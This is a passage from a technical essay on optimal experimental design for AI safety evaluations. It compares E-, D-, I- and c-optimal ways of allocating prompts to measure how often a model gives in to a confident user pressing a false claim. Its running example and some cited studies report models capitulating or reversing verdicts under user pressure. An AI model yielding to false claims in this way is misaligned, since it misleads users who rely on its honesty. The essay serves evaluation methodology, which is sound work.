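| 5 out of 10 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| 10 out of 10 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

Each corner gets 50 prompts, each edge midpoint 100 and the centre 400. Every share is a multiple of 1/20, so any budget divisible by 20 can be split without rounding.

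The rows add up to 200, 600 and 200, and so do the columns, which is the E-optimal split for one feature. Choosing confidence and length independently, each with that split, gives a different table, with 40 prompts at each corner, 120 at each edge midpoint and 360 in the centre. The share of prompts with both features at an extreme falls from 0.20 to 0.16, and the E-efficiency is only 80%. The optimal design puts both features at an extreme more often than independent choice does, because only the corners provide information about the interaction.

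Under the optimal design, the standard errors are 1.9 percentage points for the constant, 2.0 for each slope, 2.6 for each curvature and 2.8 for the interaction. When confidence was the only feature, the same budget gave 1.6 for the constant, 2.0 for the slope and 2.6 for the curvature. The evaluator can therefore also estimate the effect of conversation length and its interaction with confidence with almost no loss of precision.

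### More features, more kinds of conversation

With more features it helps to group the points by how many features are in the middle. A barycentre of depth r is a point with r features at 0 and the other k − r at −1 or +1. The set of all such points is written E with the subscript r, so E₀ contains the corners and Eₖ only the centre. There are

nᵣ = (k choose r) · 2ᵏ⁻ʳ

points in the group. With two features, E₁ contains the four edge midpoints.

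If the evaluator splits each group's share equally among its points, they only have to choose the group shares. The conditions on a and b mean that the number of features at an extreme must average 2k/5 over the prompts, and the number of pairs with both features at an extreme must average k(k − 1)/10. The shares must also add up to 1, which makes three equations for up to k + 1 shares, so there are usually many E-optimal designs. They are equally good on the criterion but differ greatly in how many kinds of conversation the evaluator has to write.

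Dette and Grigoriev searched for the designs of this form with the fewest support points, for up to 24 features. The table below shows some of their results. The middle column of shares is for a single group, and the number in brackets is how many features are at an extreme in that group.

| Features | Coefficients | Corners | Intermediate group | Centre | Support points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
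| 2 | 6 | 1/5 | 2/5 (one) | 2/5 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 3/5 (two) | 2/5 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 1/5 | 4/5 (one) | 0 | 24 |
| 5 | 21 | 2/15 | 2/3 (two) | 1/5 | 73 |
| 6 | 28 | 3/20 | 3/4 (two) | 1/10 | 125 |
| 10 | 66 | 1/7 | 6/7 (three) | 0 | 1,984 |

Except with three features, the best choice of locations was always the corners, the centre and one group of points with about a third of the features at an extreme, though the centre sometimes receives no prompts. Dette and Grigoriev conjecture that this pattern continues.

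The design for three features uses the centre of the cube and its 12 edge midpoints. *Some New Three Level Designs for the Study of Quantitative Variables* (Box and Behnken, 1960) recommended the same 13 points for industrial experiments. That version has 15 runs, three of them at the centre, and would be E-optimal with eight centre runs instead of three.

For six features, Galil and Kiefer's design has 316 support points. It puts 4% of the budget on the corners, 40% on the points with two zeros and 56% on the points with five zeros. With 1,000 prompts, each of the 64 corners gets 0.6 of a prompt. The newer design has 125 points and puts 15% on the corners, 75% on the 60 points with four zeros and 10% on the centre. Each corner then gets 2.3 prompts, each of the 60 points gets 12.5 and the centre gets 100.

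The allocation still has to be rounded, because an evaluator can't run 2.3 prompts. Rounding to 2 prompts at each corner and 13 at each of the 60 points, with the remaining 92 in the centre, lowers the E-efficiency to 90%. Pukelsheim and Rieder (1992), in *Efficient rounding of approximate designs*, recommend a method that John Quincy Adams proposed for sharing out seats in the US Congress. It multiplies every share by a common factor, rounds all fractions up, and adjusts the factor until the total is right. Here it gives 3 prompts to each corner, 12 to each of the 60 points and 88 to the centre, and the efficiency is 96%. They also prove that the fraction of efficiency lost with this method is never more than the number of support points divided by the number of prompts, on the E-criterion or any other standard one. That limit is 12.5% for a design with 125 support points and 31.6% for one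 with 316.

The evaluator can also drop half of the corners. With six features, the 32 corners that have an even number of features at −1 give the same information matrix as all 64 if they get the same 15% of the budget in total. Each of the 32 then gets 4.7 prompts, and the design has 93 support points. Box and Behnken allow the same substitution in their designs whenever the smaller set still allows slopes and interactions to be estimated separately.

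With ten features, however, the design in the table has 1,984 support points, so an evaluator with 1,000 prompts cannot run it as it stands.

### How many extremes at once?

With three or more features, an E-optimal design doesn't need prompts with every feature at an extreme. Such prompts may be hard to script convincingly, for example when the user is completely certain, presses the claim for nine turns, cites several sources and writes in broken English. The two conditions on a and b can hold as long as some prompts have at least (k + 1)/2 features, rounded up, at an extreme.

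With three features, it is enough to set two at an extreme at a time, as in the design with no corners, and with five features, three at a time are enough. The evaluator can put two thirds of the budget on the 80 points with exactly three features at an extreme and one third in the centre. Dette and Grigoriev mention this design as an alternative to the one in the table. It has 81 support points instead of 73, so the evaluator needs eight more kinds of conversation but avoids the corners and loses no precision on the criterion.

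With two features there is no such escape, because only the corners have both at an extreme.

### The ball

On the ball, a prompt with one feature at ±1 must have all the others at 0. If all k features are equally far from 0, each can be at most 1/√k away. Dette and Grigoriev found an E-optimal design with three groups of points.

| Points | Number | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature at ±1/√k | 2ᵏ | k²/(k² + 2k + 2) |
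| One feature at ±1, the rest at 0 | 2k | k/(k² + 2k + 2) |
| Centre | 1 | (k + 2)/(k² + 2k + 2) |

The derivation resembles the one for the cube. Let a, b and c be the averages of x₁², x₁²x₂² and x₁⁴ over the prompts; c no longer equals a. Interactions have eigenvalue b and differences between curvatures have c − b, so equating them gives c = 2b. At every support point except the centre, the squared features add up to 1, which implies a = c + (k − 1)b = (k + 1)b. The remaining eigenvalue equation becomes 1 − b = (k + 1)²b, and the smallest eigenvalue is

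b = 1/(k² + 2k + 2)

A certificate again confirms the guess. On the ball, the certificate depends only on the distance from the centre and reaches its maximum at distances 0 and 1, so every E-optimal design has all its prompts at the centre or on the surface.

With two features and 1,000 prompts, each of the four diagonal points (±0.71, ±0.71) gets 100 prompts, each of the four points on the axes gets 50, and the centre gets 400. In the running example, the diagonal points have a confidence of about 1.5 or 8.5 and a length of 2.2 or 7.8 turns. The number of turns must be whole, so the evaluator might use 2 and 8 turns and move the confidence inwards to 1.7 and 8.3 to stay within the ball.

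### What it costs to leave out extreme combinations

The variance of the worst-estimated combination of coefficients, per prompt and per unit of noise variance, is 5 on the cube for any number of features. On the ball it is 10 with two features, 17 with three and 37 with five. With five features, the smallest eigenvalue is therefore 1/37 on the ball and 1/5 on the cube, so an evaluator confined to the ball needs 7,400 prompts to match the precision of 1,000 on the cube. With 1,000 prompts in each case, the standard error of the worst-estimated combination is 7.7 percentage points on the ball and 2.8 on the cube.

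Much of this is due to the interactions. To estimate the coefficient of x₁x₂, the evaluator needs prompts where the product is far from zero. On the cube, a single prompt can make the product ±1 for every pair of features. On the ball, the squared features add up to at most 1, so the squared products, averaged over all pairs, can't exceed 1/k². With five features, at least one interaction must therefore have an average squared product of 1/25 or less across the prompts, so no design can raise λ above 1/25.

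The loss affects the coefficients and any prediction outside the ball. Inside the ball, the smallest worst-case standard error that a design can achieve for the fitted failure rate is still σ√(p/N). Suppose an evaluator with two features wants the failure rate at a point outside the ball, for a completely certain user who continues for nine turns. The E-optimal design for the cube includes such conversations, and the fitted rate has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. With the E-optimal design for the ball, the evaluator has to extrapolate, and the standard error is 6.4 points even if the quadratic model is exactly right there.

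The rarity of these conversations among real users is a weak reason to leave them out of the test, unless the quadratic model fits poorly at the corners. It does justify giving them little weight when calculating an overall failure rate.

### Central composite designs and rotatability

Experimenters who fit quadratic surfaces often use a central composite design, which consists of the corners of a cube, two points on each axis and some runs at the centre. Dette and Grigoriev point out that such designs are not optimal for the quadratic model. Sometimes only the share of prompts at each point is wrong. With two features on the square, for example, a central composite design can have the same nine points as the E-optimal design, but dividing the prompts equally among them gives a smallest eigenvalue of 1/9 and an E-efficiency of 56%.

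For up to four features on the cube, giving 1/5 of the prompts to the corners, k/5 to the axis points and the rest to the centre would fix this. With five features, the corners and axis points would need 6/5 of the prompts, so no allocation over these points is E-optimal for five or more features. On the ball, the E-optimal design uses the points of a central composite design for any number of features, but the shares are unequal. With two features, each diagonal point gets twice as many prompts as each axis point.

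Those unequal shares mean the design is not rotatable, a property many experimenters want. A design is rotatable if the prediction variance depends only on the distance from the centre, not on the direction. Montana State University's *Rotatability*, a set of lecture notes, explains that this is useful because the experimenter often doesn't know in advance where precise predictions will matter most. The same notes consider the property unimportant when the region is a cube.

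On the ball, a symmetric design is rotatable exactly when c = 3b. The E-optimal design has c = 2b, so the standard error of the fitted failure rate depends on direction as well as distance from the center. With two features and 1,000 prompts, it is 4.0 percentage points at (1, 0) and 3.5 at (0.71, 0.71), although both points are at distance 1.

The D-optimal design on the ball is rotatable, because rotating the axes recodes the coefficients linearly, and a linear recoding doesn't change which design is D-optimal. It can change which design is E-optimal, because rotating a surface can change the length of its coefficient vector. For example, the surface x₁² − x₂² has coefficients 1 and −1, so its coefficient vector has length √2. Rotating the surface by 45 degrees gives 2x₁x₂ (up to sign), whose coefficient vector has length 2.

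Draper and Pukelsheim (1994), in *On third order rotatability*, trace the non-rotatable optimum to this choice of coding. They instead enter each product twice, as x₁x₂ and x₂x₁, which has the same effect here as entering it once as √2·x₁x₂. Rotating the axes then leaves all lengths unchanged, and the best rotatable design is also the best design overall.

With the ordinary coding, requiring rotatability lowers E-efficiency, but not by much. The best rotatable design has an E-efficiency of 86% with two features and 88% with five. For two features, it spreads 24/35 of the budget evenly around the edge of the circle and puts the rest at the centre. An evaluator doesn't need infinitely many kinds of prompt to do this. Draper and Pukelsheim (1998) note in *Polynomial representations for response surface modeling* that a central composite design can reproduce the required averages. Eight equally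 spaced points on the circle are enough, with about 86 of the 1,000 prompts at each and 314 at the centre.

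## Does estimating the coefficients well give the best map of the failure rate?

Evaluators who fit a quadratic surface will mostly use it as a map of the failure rate. E-optimality limits the errors in the coefficients, but the best design for the coefficients may not be the best for the fitted failure rates.

### Three allocations on the square

With two features, confidence and length, that each run from −1 to +1, a budget of 1,000 prompts and the same noise variance everywhere, the E-optimal design puts 50 prompts at each corner, 100 at each edge midpoint and 400 in the centre. The obvious alternatives are the D-optimal design and uniform random sampling, where every combination of the two features is equally likely.

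The D-optimal design uses the same nine points. As before, let a be the share of prompts with a given feature at an extreme and b the share with both. The determinant formula in Dette and Grigoriev then becomes

a²b(a − b)(a + b − 2a²)

which is largest at about a = 0.743 and b = 0.583. This means 146 prompts at each corner, 80 at each edge midpoint and 96 in the centre. Inverting the information matrix gives a prediction variance of

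6 − 5.38[x₁²(1 − x₁²) + x₂²(1 − x₂²)]

This never exceeds 6, the number of coefficients, so by Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem the design is also G-optimal. For the E-optimal design, the same calculation gives

[30 − 5(x₁² + x₂²) + 60(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴) + 50x₁²x₂²]/14

Under uniform sampling, x₁² averages 1/3, x₁⁴ averages 1/5 and x₁²x₂² averages 1/9. These three values determine the information matrix for random sampling and give the average of each prediction variance over the square.

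| | E-optimal | D- and G-optimal | Uniform random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest eigenvalue of M | 0.200 | 0.099 | 0.072 |
| Prediction variance in the centre | 2.1 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| At an edge midpoint | 6.1 | 6.0 | 10.3 |
| At a corner (the maximum) | 13.6 | 6.0 | 26 |
| Average over the square | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.0 |

The E-optimal design has the lowest average of the three, even though its criterion ignores the fitted surface. It is more precise than the D-optimal design over about two thirds of the square, and more precise than uniform random sampling at every point.

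The E-optimal design estimates the failure rate less precisely at the corners than the D-optimal design does. With σ = 0.4, its standard error there is 4.7 percentage points, against 3.1 for the D-optimal design. An evaluator using the E-optimal shares would need about 2,260 prompts to match the precision of 1,000 D-optimal prompts at the corners. In the centre, the E-optimal design is more precise, with a standard error of 1.9 points against 3.1.

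The estimated failure rate is less accurate at the corners because every term in the model has size 1 there, so errors in all six coefficients count in full. Of the 13.6, the two slopes together contribute 5, the interaction another 5, and the constant and squares the rest. In the middle of the square, the slope and interaction terms are close to zero, so errors in their coefficients have little effect.

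Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on where the serious failures are. A conversation in which a completely certain user presses a false claim for nine turns is at a corner, and a developer may care more about it than about all the moderate conversations together. The E-optimal design is least precise at such corners, where someone looking for the worst case is most likely to look.

### The answer changes with the coding

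The good average is partly luck, because it depends on coding the features from −1 to +1. Shifting the features' origin can change the E-optimal allocation, as can rescaling them.

Suppose there is one feature, the user's confidence, and the evaluator codes it from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1 by setting z = (x + 1)/2. The prompts and the true failure rates stay the same, but the coefficients change. The constant is now the failure rate for the most hesitant user instead of a moderately confident one, and the coefficient of z² is four times that of x².

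The Chebyshev polynomial for this interval is 8z² − 8z + 1. The squares of its coefficients add up to 129, and the function

(8z² − 8z + 1)²/129

never exceeds 1/129 between 0 and 1. It is therefore a certificate for any design with a smallest eigenvalue of 1/129. The design that reaches this value puts 41/129 of the prompts at the lowest confidence, 64/129 in the middle and 24/129 at the highest, or about 32%, 50% and 19% instead of 20%, 60% and 20%.

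The D-optimal design stays at thirds, because recoding divides the determinant of every design's information matrix by the same number, here 64.

Changing the coding from −1-to-1 to 0-to-1 does fairly little harm, since each coding's E-optimal design is 92% efficient under the other. Skipping the coding and entering the raters' scores from 0 to 10 does more harm.

| Coding of confidence | Prompts at lowest, middle, highest | Standard errors of the fitted rate there |
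|---|---|---|
| −1 to +1, E-optimal | 200, 600, 200 | 2.8, 1.6, 2.8 |
| −2 to +2, E-optimal | 94, 812, 94 | 4.1, 1.4, 4.1 |
| 0 to 1, E-optimal | 318, 496, 186 | 2.2, 1.8, 2.9 |
| 0 to 10, E-optimal | 754, 196, 50 | 1.5, 2.9, 5.7 |
| Any of these, D-optimal | 333, 334, 333 | 2.2, 2.2, 2.2 |

With raw scores, the E-optimal design allocates three quarters of the prompts to users who express no confidence. The slope is the change in failure rate per point on a ten-point scale, so both the slope and its error are small. The constant's error does not shrink in this way, so the design uses most of the prompts to reduce it. Measured in the −1-to-1 coding, this allocation has an efficiency of 33%, which is worse than spreading the prompts evenly. The software's output would not warn the evaluator, because the design is E-optimal for the model they entered.

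### A coding in which random sampling is E-optimal

It is possible to choose a coding that makes uniform random sampling E-optimal. Replace the six terms of the model with

1, √3x₁, √3x₂, (√5/2)(3x₁² − 1), (√5/2)(3x₂² − 1), 3x₁x₂

These functions describe the same set of quadratic surfaces. They are orthonormal under the uniform distribution, which means that each function times itself averages 1 over the square, and the product of any two different functions averages 0. The entries of the information matrix M are the averages of these products over the prompts. So if the prompts are spread uniformly over the square, M is the identity matrix and all its eigenvalues are 1.

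No design can make λ larger than 1. The first function is the constant 1, and its square averages 1 over any set of prompts, so the combination consisting of the constant alone has cᵀMc = 1 under every design. Uniform random sampling reaches this limit, so it is E-optimal. In the original coding, its E-efficiency was 36%.

In the orthonormal coding, the length of a coefficient vector equals the root-mean-square size of the surface over the square. The smallest eigenvalue, λ, therefore concerns the map directly, because it measures how small an error can be at the prompts relative to its size across the region. In *Optimal sampling for least-squares approximation*, Adcock (2024) bounds the root-mean-square error of a fitted function by an expression that grows with 1/√λ.

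A real random sample only comes close to the identity matrix. By a bound in the same survey, λ stays above 1/2 with 95% probability if the evaluator draws at least about 810 prompts for two features, or about 5,200 for five. Fewer may be enough. These numbers grow in proportion to the maximum prediction variance under uniform sampling, which is 26 for two features and 131 for five. Adcock's remedy is to draw more often where that variance is high, such as in the corners, and to weight the responses to compensate. This would reduce the 810 prompts to about 190.

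However, E-optimality in this coding is a poor guide to how good a design is. With one feature, another E-optimal design puts 1/6 of the prompts at each end and 2/3 in the middle. It estimates the slope as precisely as uniform sampling does, estimates the curvature with 40% of the variance, and is no worse for any combination of coefficients. An evaluator should always prefer it, but the criterion gives both designs the same score, λ = 1, because the constant term prevents a higher one.

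The argument works for any distribution of prompts varied enough to fit a quadratic. Let B be the average of f(x)f(x)ᵀ over the conversations that a deployed model receives. If we factor B as LLᵀ and use L⁻¹f(x) as the new terms, the information matrix of a random sample from deployment is the identity on average, and the constant still has mean square 1 under every design. So a random sample of prompts from the logs is E-optimal under a coding tailored to the deployment distribution.

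The evaluator whose prompts all sounded more or less like a normal user placed 200 at −0.2, 600 at 0 and 200 at +0.2. If deployment looks like that, the feature can be rescaled so that ±0.2 becomes ±1, and the design is then fully E-efficient. In the original −1-to-1 coding, its efficiency is about 0.2%. Both figures are right, because the design is fine for predicting failures among users who write like its prompts and nearly useless for anyone else.

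Dette, Melas and Pepelyshev (2005), in *Optimal designs for three-dimensional shape analysis with spherical harmonic descriptors*, studied how to describe the shape of a solid object by measuring its radius in many directions, using a standard set of orthonormal functions on the sphere. They proved that spreading the measurements uniformly over the sphere, which again gives the identity matrix, is optimal for E, D and every other criterion in Kiefer's family. Because a sphere has no corners, the prediction variance under uniform sampling is the same in every direction, while on the square it ranges from 2.9 to 26.

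### In defence of E-optimality

E-optimality is still a principled criterion, but the evaluator has to choose a coding in which the length of a coefficient vector is worth controlling.

Sometimes the evaluator wants to know the coefficients themselves. For example, θ₁₂ shows whether the effect of confidence grows as the conversation gets longer, and θ₁₁ largely determines whether failures peak at medium confidence. If −1 and +1 stand for the ends of the range under test, all six coefficients are in percentage points of failure rate. No term they multiply is larger than 1 in size, so an error of one point in a coefficient moves the fitted rate by at most one point anywhere on the square. *Factoring A-Optimality into D-Optimality and Sphericity* (Karl, 2026) follows this convention and notes that it makes the choice of units irrelevant. Scoring confidence out of 100 instead of 10 changes nothing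 as long as the lowest and highest settings remain the same. The evaluator still has to choose the range, and a wider one would give a different design, but that choice is about users rather than how the software scores confidence.

Another option is to standardise the criterion by dividing each coefficient's standard error by the smallest value that any design could achieve for it. A coefficient that is hard to estimate under every design then no longer dominates the criterion. Holger Dette proposed "standardized" criteria in 1997, and *Saturated locally optimal designs under differentiable optimality criteria* (2014) takes up his proposal.

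For one feature coded from −1 to +1, standardising changes the E-optimal shares from 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 to 3/14, 8/14 and 3/14. Coding from −2 to +2 now gives the same shares, so the scale no longer matters, but the origin still does. If zero is the lowest confidence, the standardised shares are 13/24, 1/3 and 1/8, whether the top of the scale is 1 or 10. This puts 54% of the prompts at one end, which is better than 75% but still more than half.

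A simpler fix may suit evaluators who want to know how the failure rate changes but not how high it is. They can treat the constant as a nuisance parameter, a coefficient that the model must include but whose value is of no interest. *Multiparameter Maximum Information States for Coherent Diffraction Measurements* (Verreussel, Seifert and Mosk, 2026) describes how to remove such parameters from the information matrix while still allowing for the uncertainty they cause. With one feature coded from −1 to +1, the E-optimal design for the slope and curvature alone puts 250 prompts at −1, 500 at 0 and 250 at +1.

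The best argument for E-optimality is probably that it protects against terms that the data can barely identify. Laky, Lilonfe and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Experimental Design using Eigenvalue-Based Criteria with Pyomo.DoE*, recommend it when one or more combinations of parameters remain poorly determined, a constant problem in the chemical process models they build. They also warn that D-optimal designs can favour directions that are already well measured, because a large gain in one eigenvalue can raise the determinant while another stays small.

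That warning is fair but easy to overstate. The determinant is zero if any eigenvalue is zero, so a D-optimal design never leaves a coefficient unidentified, and adding a fixed amount of information raises the determinant most in the weakest direction. On the square, the D-optimal design's smallest eigenvalue is half of the best possible one, a real but moderate loss. E-optimality is more useful when the prompts already exist. In logs, for example, confident users may also write long conversations. The smallest eigenvalue and its eigenvector will show which combination of effects the data can't separate, and the evaluator can then write new prompts to fix this.

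### Choosing the criterion by the question

An I-optimal design aims for a good map overall by minimising the average prediction variance. The result doesn't depend on the coding, because the fitted failure rate at a point is the same in every coding. *Optimal subsampling designs* (2023) notes more generally that a criterion which averages the variances of several combinations of coefficients doesn't depend on the coding only if the combinations change along with it, as they do automatically for predictions.

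For two features, the I-optimal design puts about 91 prompts at each corner, 91 at each edge midpoint and 272 in the centre. Its average prediction variance is 3.6, compared with 4.0 for the E-optimal design and 4.6 for the D-optimal one. At a corner, its variance is 8.7, compared with 13.6 for the E-optimal design. Its smallest eigenvalue is 0.181, which makes it 91% efficient on the E-criterion. On this square, an evaluator who mainly wants a map of the failure rate has little reason to prefer the E-optimal design.

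The I-optimal design's advantage over the D-optimal one can be larger with more features. Karl compared designs of 26 runs for a quadratic model with five features and found that the I-optimal design had about 35% lower average prediction variance than the D-optimal one. Karl explains the gap by splitting the I-criterion into two factors, the D-criterion and a measure of how close the confidence ellipsoid is to a sphere in the coding that is orthonormal for the distribution of interest. The D-optimal design was 5% better on the first factor but had only 62% of the I-optimal design's score on the second. Karl also warns against pursuing roundness for its own sake. Random sampling from the distribution of interest gives a perfect sphere, but the sphere can be large. For two features, random sampling has an average variance of 6.0, the highest in the table above.

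An evaluator can weight the average over the square by how often each kind of conversation occurs in deployment, or by how much harm a failure there would do. *Ascent with Quadratic Assistance for the Construction of Exact Experimental Designs* (2018) shows that an I-optimal design is A-optimal (it has the smallest sum of coefficient variances) in a transformed model, so software for finding A-optimal designs can also find I-optimal ones.

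G-optimality suits an evaluator who must guarantee a certain precision everywhere, for instance because nobody knows which corner is dangerous. However, *Design choice and machine learning model performances* (2022) rejects G-optimality in favour of I-optimality on the grounds that lowering the maximum variance raises the variance over much of the region. In the two-feature case, the I-optimal design is indeed more precise than the G-optimal one over almost four fifths of the square.

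If only one question matters, a c-optimal design answers it with the fewest prompts. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for several such questions, again with 1,000 prompts and σ = 0.4. The "Best possible" column uses a different design in each row.

| Quantity | Best possible | E-optimal | D- and G-optimal | I-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate over the square | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
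| Slope for confidence | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Curvature for confidence | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Interaction of confidence and length | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Failure rate at one corner | 1.3 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Corner minus centre | 2.5 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

The first row favours random sampling. If the evaluator wants only the overall failure rate for a known mix of users, drawing prompts at random from that mix is c-optimal, and the plain average of the graded outcomes is correct even if the surface isn't quadratic. The E-optimal design does almost as well when the mix is uniform. The D-optimal design has a standard error about 60% higher because it puts more than half of its prompts at the corners.

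The last row is the difference between how often the model gives in to a completely certain user after nine turns and how often it gives in to a moderately confident one after five. A contrast like this might decide whether a model is ready for release. The c-optimal design puts 500 prompts on each of these two conversations and none on the rest, which gives a standard error of 2.5 points. The E-optimal design would need more than four times as many prompts to match that. But an evaluator who chooses the c-optimal design will have no estimate of the failure rate for any other conversation, and won't be able to tell whether the increase came from the user's confidence or from the extra turns.

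## How does a pass-or-fail outcome change the allocation?

The designs above assume that every outcome is equally noisy, which is wrong for outcomes that are either a pass or a fail. If the failure rate at some combination of features is r, a single outcome has variance r(1 − r). This is 0.25 when half of the conversations fail, 0.21 when 30% do and 0.0099 when 1% do. (Statisticians usually write p(1 − p), but p already stands for the number of coefficients.)

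A quadratic is also an awkward shape for a failure rate, because it can go below 0 or above 1. Suppose a model gives in to the false claim in 1% of conversations with the most hesitant users, 5% with moderately confident users and 30% with completely certain ones. The quadratic through these three rates falls to zero at a confidence of about −0.7, so a little noise in the data can make the fitted failure rate negative.

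### The logistic model

The usual solution is to fit the quadratic to the log-odds of failure instead. With one feature, the logistic model is

log(r/(1 − r)) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

The log-odds can take any value, and each value corresponds to a rate between 0 and 1. In the example, the log-odds are −4.60, −2.94 and −0.85, and the coefficients are β₀ = −2.94, β₁ = 1.87 and β₂ = 0.22. Because β₂ is small compared with β₁, the log-odds are close to a straight line, although the failure rate itself curves sharply upwards.

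The evaluator estimates the coefficients by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed outcomes most probable. With many prompts, the estimates have a covariance of about M⁻¹/N, where the information matrix is now

M = w₁r₁(1 − r₁) f(x₍₁₎)f(x₍₁₎)ᵀ + … + wₙrₙ(1 − rₙ) f(x₍ₙ₎)f(x₍ₙ₎)ᵀ

and rᵢ is the failure rate at the i-th support point. The only change from the earlier matrix is the factor r(1 − r), which also absorbs the noise variance σ².

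*Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (Atkinson and Woods, 2015) gives a general formula for this factor, which is the squared slope of the failure rate with respect to the modelled quantity, divided by the variance of an outcome. For log-odds, the slope and the variance are both r(1 − r), so the factor is r(1 − r). If the quadratic describes the failure rate itself, the slope is 1 and the factor is 1/(r(1 − r)). A prompt that rarely produces a failure therefore carries a lot of information about the failure rate and very little about the log-odds.

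### One example on two scales

Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 prompts and can only write conversations at confidence levels −1, 0 and +1, where the failure rates are 1%, 5% and 30%. With n prompts at a level whose failure rate is r, the estimated rate has variance r(1 − r)/n, and the estimated log-odds have variance of about 1/(n·r(1 − r)).

The evaluator minimises the largest of three such variances by making them equal. For the failure rates, this requires each level's share to be proportional to r(1 − r), which gives about 4%, 18% and 79%. For the log-odds, each share must be proportional to 1/(r(1 − r)), which gives about 80%, 17% and 4%. The table compares these two allocations with three others. Cells with three numbers list them in order of confidence, and the standard errors of the rates are in percentage points.

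| Allocation | Prompts | Standard errors of rates | Standard errors of log-odds | Chance of no failures at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variance for the three rates | 37, 178, 785 | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 | 1.65, 0.34, 0.08 | 69% |
| E-optimal, quadratic in the rate | 48, 477, 475 | 1.4, 1.0, 2.1 | 1.45, 0.21, 0.10 | 62% |
| D-optimal, either model | 333, 334, 333 | 0.5, 1.2, 2.5 | 0.55, 0.25, 0.12 | 3.5% |
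| E-optimal, logistic | 487, 464, 49 | 0.5, 1.0, 6.5 | 0.46, 0.21, 0.31 | 0.7% |
| Equal variance for the three log-odds | 796, 166, 38 | 0.4, 1.7, 7.4 | 0.36, 0.36, 0.35 | 0.03% |

The allocations nearly reverse because a low failure rate is easy to estimate accurately in absolute terms but hard in relative terms. In 100 conversations with a failure rate of 1%, the evaluator will almost certainly see between zero and three failures. The estimate will then be within two percentage points of the truth, but it could easily be 0% or 2%, an error as large as the true rate. At a failure rate of 30%, 100 conversations can easily give an estimate that is nine points off, but that error is less than a third of the true rate.

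The E-optimal shares for the logistic coefficients come from the same kind of certificate as before, with the extra factor r(1 − r). Take the difference between two log-odds curves that equals 10.05, −4.59 and 2.18 at the three levels. Apart from the alternating signs, these numbers are 1/√(r(1 − r)). The coefficients of this difference are (−4.59, −3.93, 10.70), and their squares add up to 151. Dividing by the length gives a unit vector c for which

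r(1 − r)(cᵀf(x))² = 1/151

at all three levels. No allocation over these levels can therefore have a smallest eigenvalue above 1/151, and shares of 48.7%, 46.4% and 4.9% reach it. For comparison, the split of 200, 600 and 200 that was E-optimal under equal noise has an efficiency of 55% here.

The D-optimal allocation stays at thirds whatever the failure rates are. With three levels and three coefficients, the determinant of M is 4 times the product of the three shares and the three factors, so the failure rates only multiply it by a constant. Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem still holds, but for the prediction variance multiplied by r(1 − r), which Fackle Fornius (2007) plots in *D-optimal Designs for Quadratic Logistic Regression Models* to check designs. This quantity is the variance of the fitted failure rate divided by the variance of one outcome. It is a compromise between the absolute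 scale and the log-odds scale, and the split into thirds minimizes its maximum.

### Which scale does a safety evaluator need?

Absolute errors matter if the goal is to estimate how many bad conversations a deployment will produce, and they matter more for the most common kinds of user. (For estimating one overall rate over a known mix of users, Neyman allocation gives the best shares of prompts.) Absolute errors are also the natural choice when failures are common and mild.

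For rare and serious failures, the log-odds seem more useful. When r is small, the log-odds are nearly the logarithm of the rate, so a standard error of 0.36 gives a 95% interval from about half the rate to twice the rate. Suppose a developer would release a model that gives in to hesitant users once in 1,000 conversations, but not one that gives in once in 100. With 37 prompts, the evaluator would see no failures 96% of the time with the first model and 69% of the time with the second, so the test hardly distinguishes them. With 796 prompts, the chances of seeing no failures are 45% and 0.03%.

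However, the log-odds scale has no cutoff below which failures are too rare to matter. If hesitant users got a failure in only one conversation in 10,000, equalising the variances of the log-odds would take 99.7% of the budget for them. Most evaluators would not want to use that much to distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from one in 20,000. They can avoid this by choosing the lowest failure rate they care about and substituting it for any smaller rate when they calculate the shares.

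The even split is a reasonable choice for an evaluator who can't choose between the scales. It gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points for the 1% rate and 2.5 percentage points for the 30% rate.

### Placing prompts when the answer is unknown

All the shares in the table except the D-optimal ones depend on the failure rates the test is meant to estimate. Statisticians call a design locally optimal if it is optimal only when the assumed coefficients are right. In *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models*, Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues (2006) point out that this dependence on unknown coefficients affects the D-, E- and G-criteria alike. They surveyed 25 years of attempts to solve the problem and concluded that it was still largely unresolved.

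A wrong guess about the failure rates can make the allocation much less efficient. Huang and Zhang found that as the user sounded more confident, one model reversed its verdict more often and another less often. If an evaluator uses the E-optimal logistic shares for assumed rates of 1%, 5% and 30%, but the true rates are 30%, 5% and 1%, the E-efficiency is 14%. By that criterion, 1,000 prompts are only as informative as about 140 allocated optimally.

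When the evaluator can choose the levels, the best choice also depends on the failure rates. For the assumed logistic curve, the E-optimal design over the whole range puts 45% of the prompts at −1, 43% at 0.36 and 12% at +1. The middle group moves from a confidence score of 5 out of 10 to 6.8, where the failure rate is nearly 10% instead of 5% and each prompt gives almost twice as much information. The best design restricted to −1, 0 and +1 is 74% as efficient as this one. An evaluator who has to use an uninformative level compensates by running more prompts there.

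Atkinson and Woods show the same tendency in the simplest case, where the log-odds are linear in one feature and the range is wide. The D-optimal design puts half the observations where the probability of the outcome is 17.6% and half where it is 82.4%. If the true slope is four times steeper than assumed, the chosen points lie so far out that nearly all the outcomes at each point are the same, and the efficiency falls to 6%. If the true slope is four times shallower, the efficiency is still 42%, so overestimating the slope loses less efficiency than underestimating it in this case.

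Atkinson and Woods suggest as a rule of thumb that an informative experiment should keep the probability of failure between 15% and 85%. Many safety evaluations can't follow this rule. In the medical trials by Ping and colleagues, models gave in at most 7% of the time on average in any setting, so the rule would exclude most ordinary conversations.

With two features, the D-optimal design for a quadratic logistic model is a distortion of the familiar three-by-three grid. Atkinson and Woods follow it through a family of surfaces with log-odds

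1 + γ(2x₁ + 2x₂ − x₁x₂ − 1.5x₁² + 1.5x₂²)

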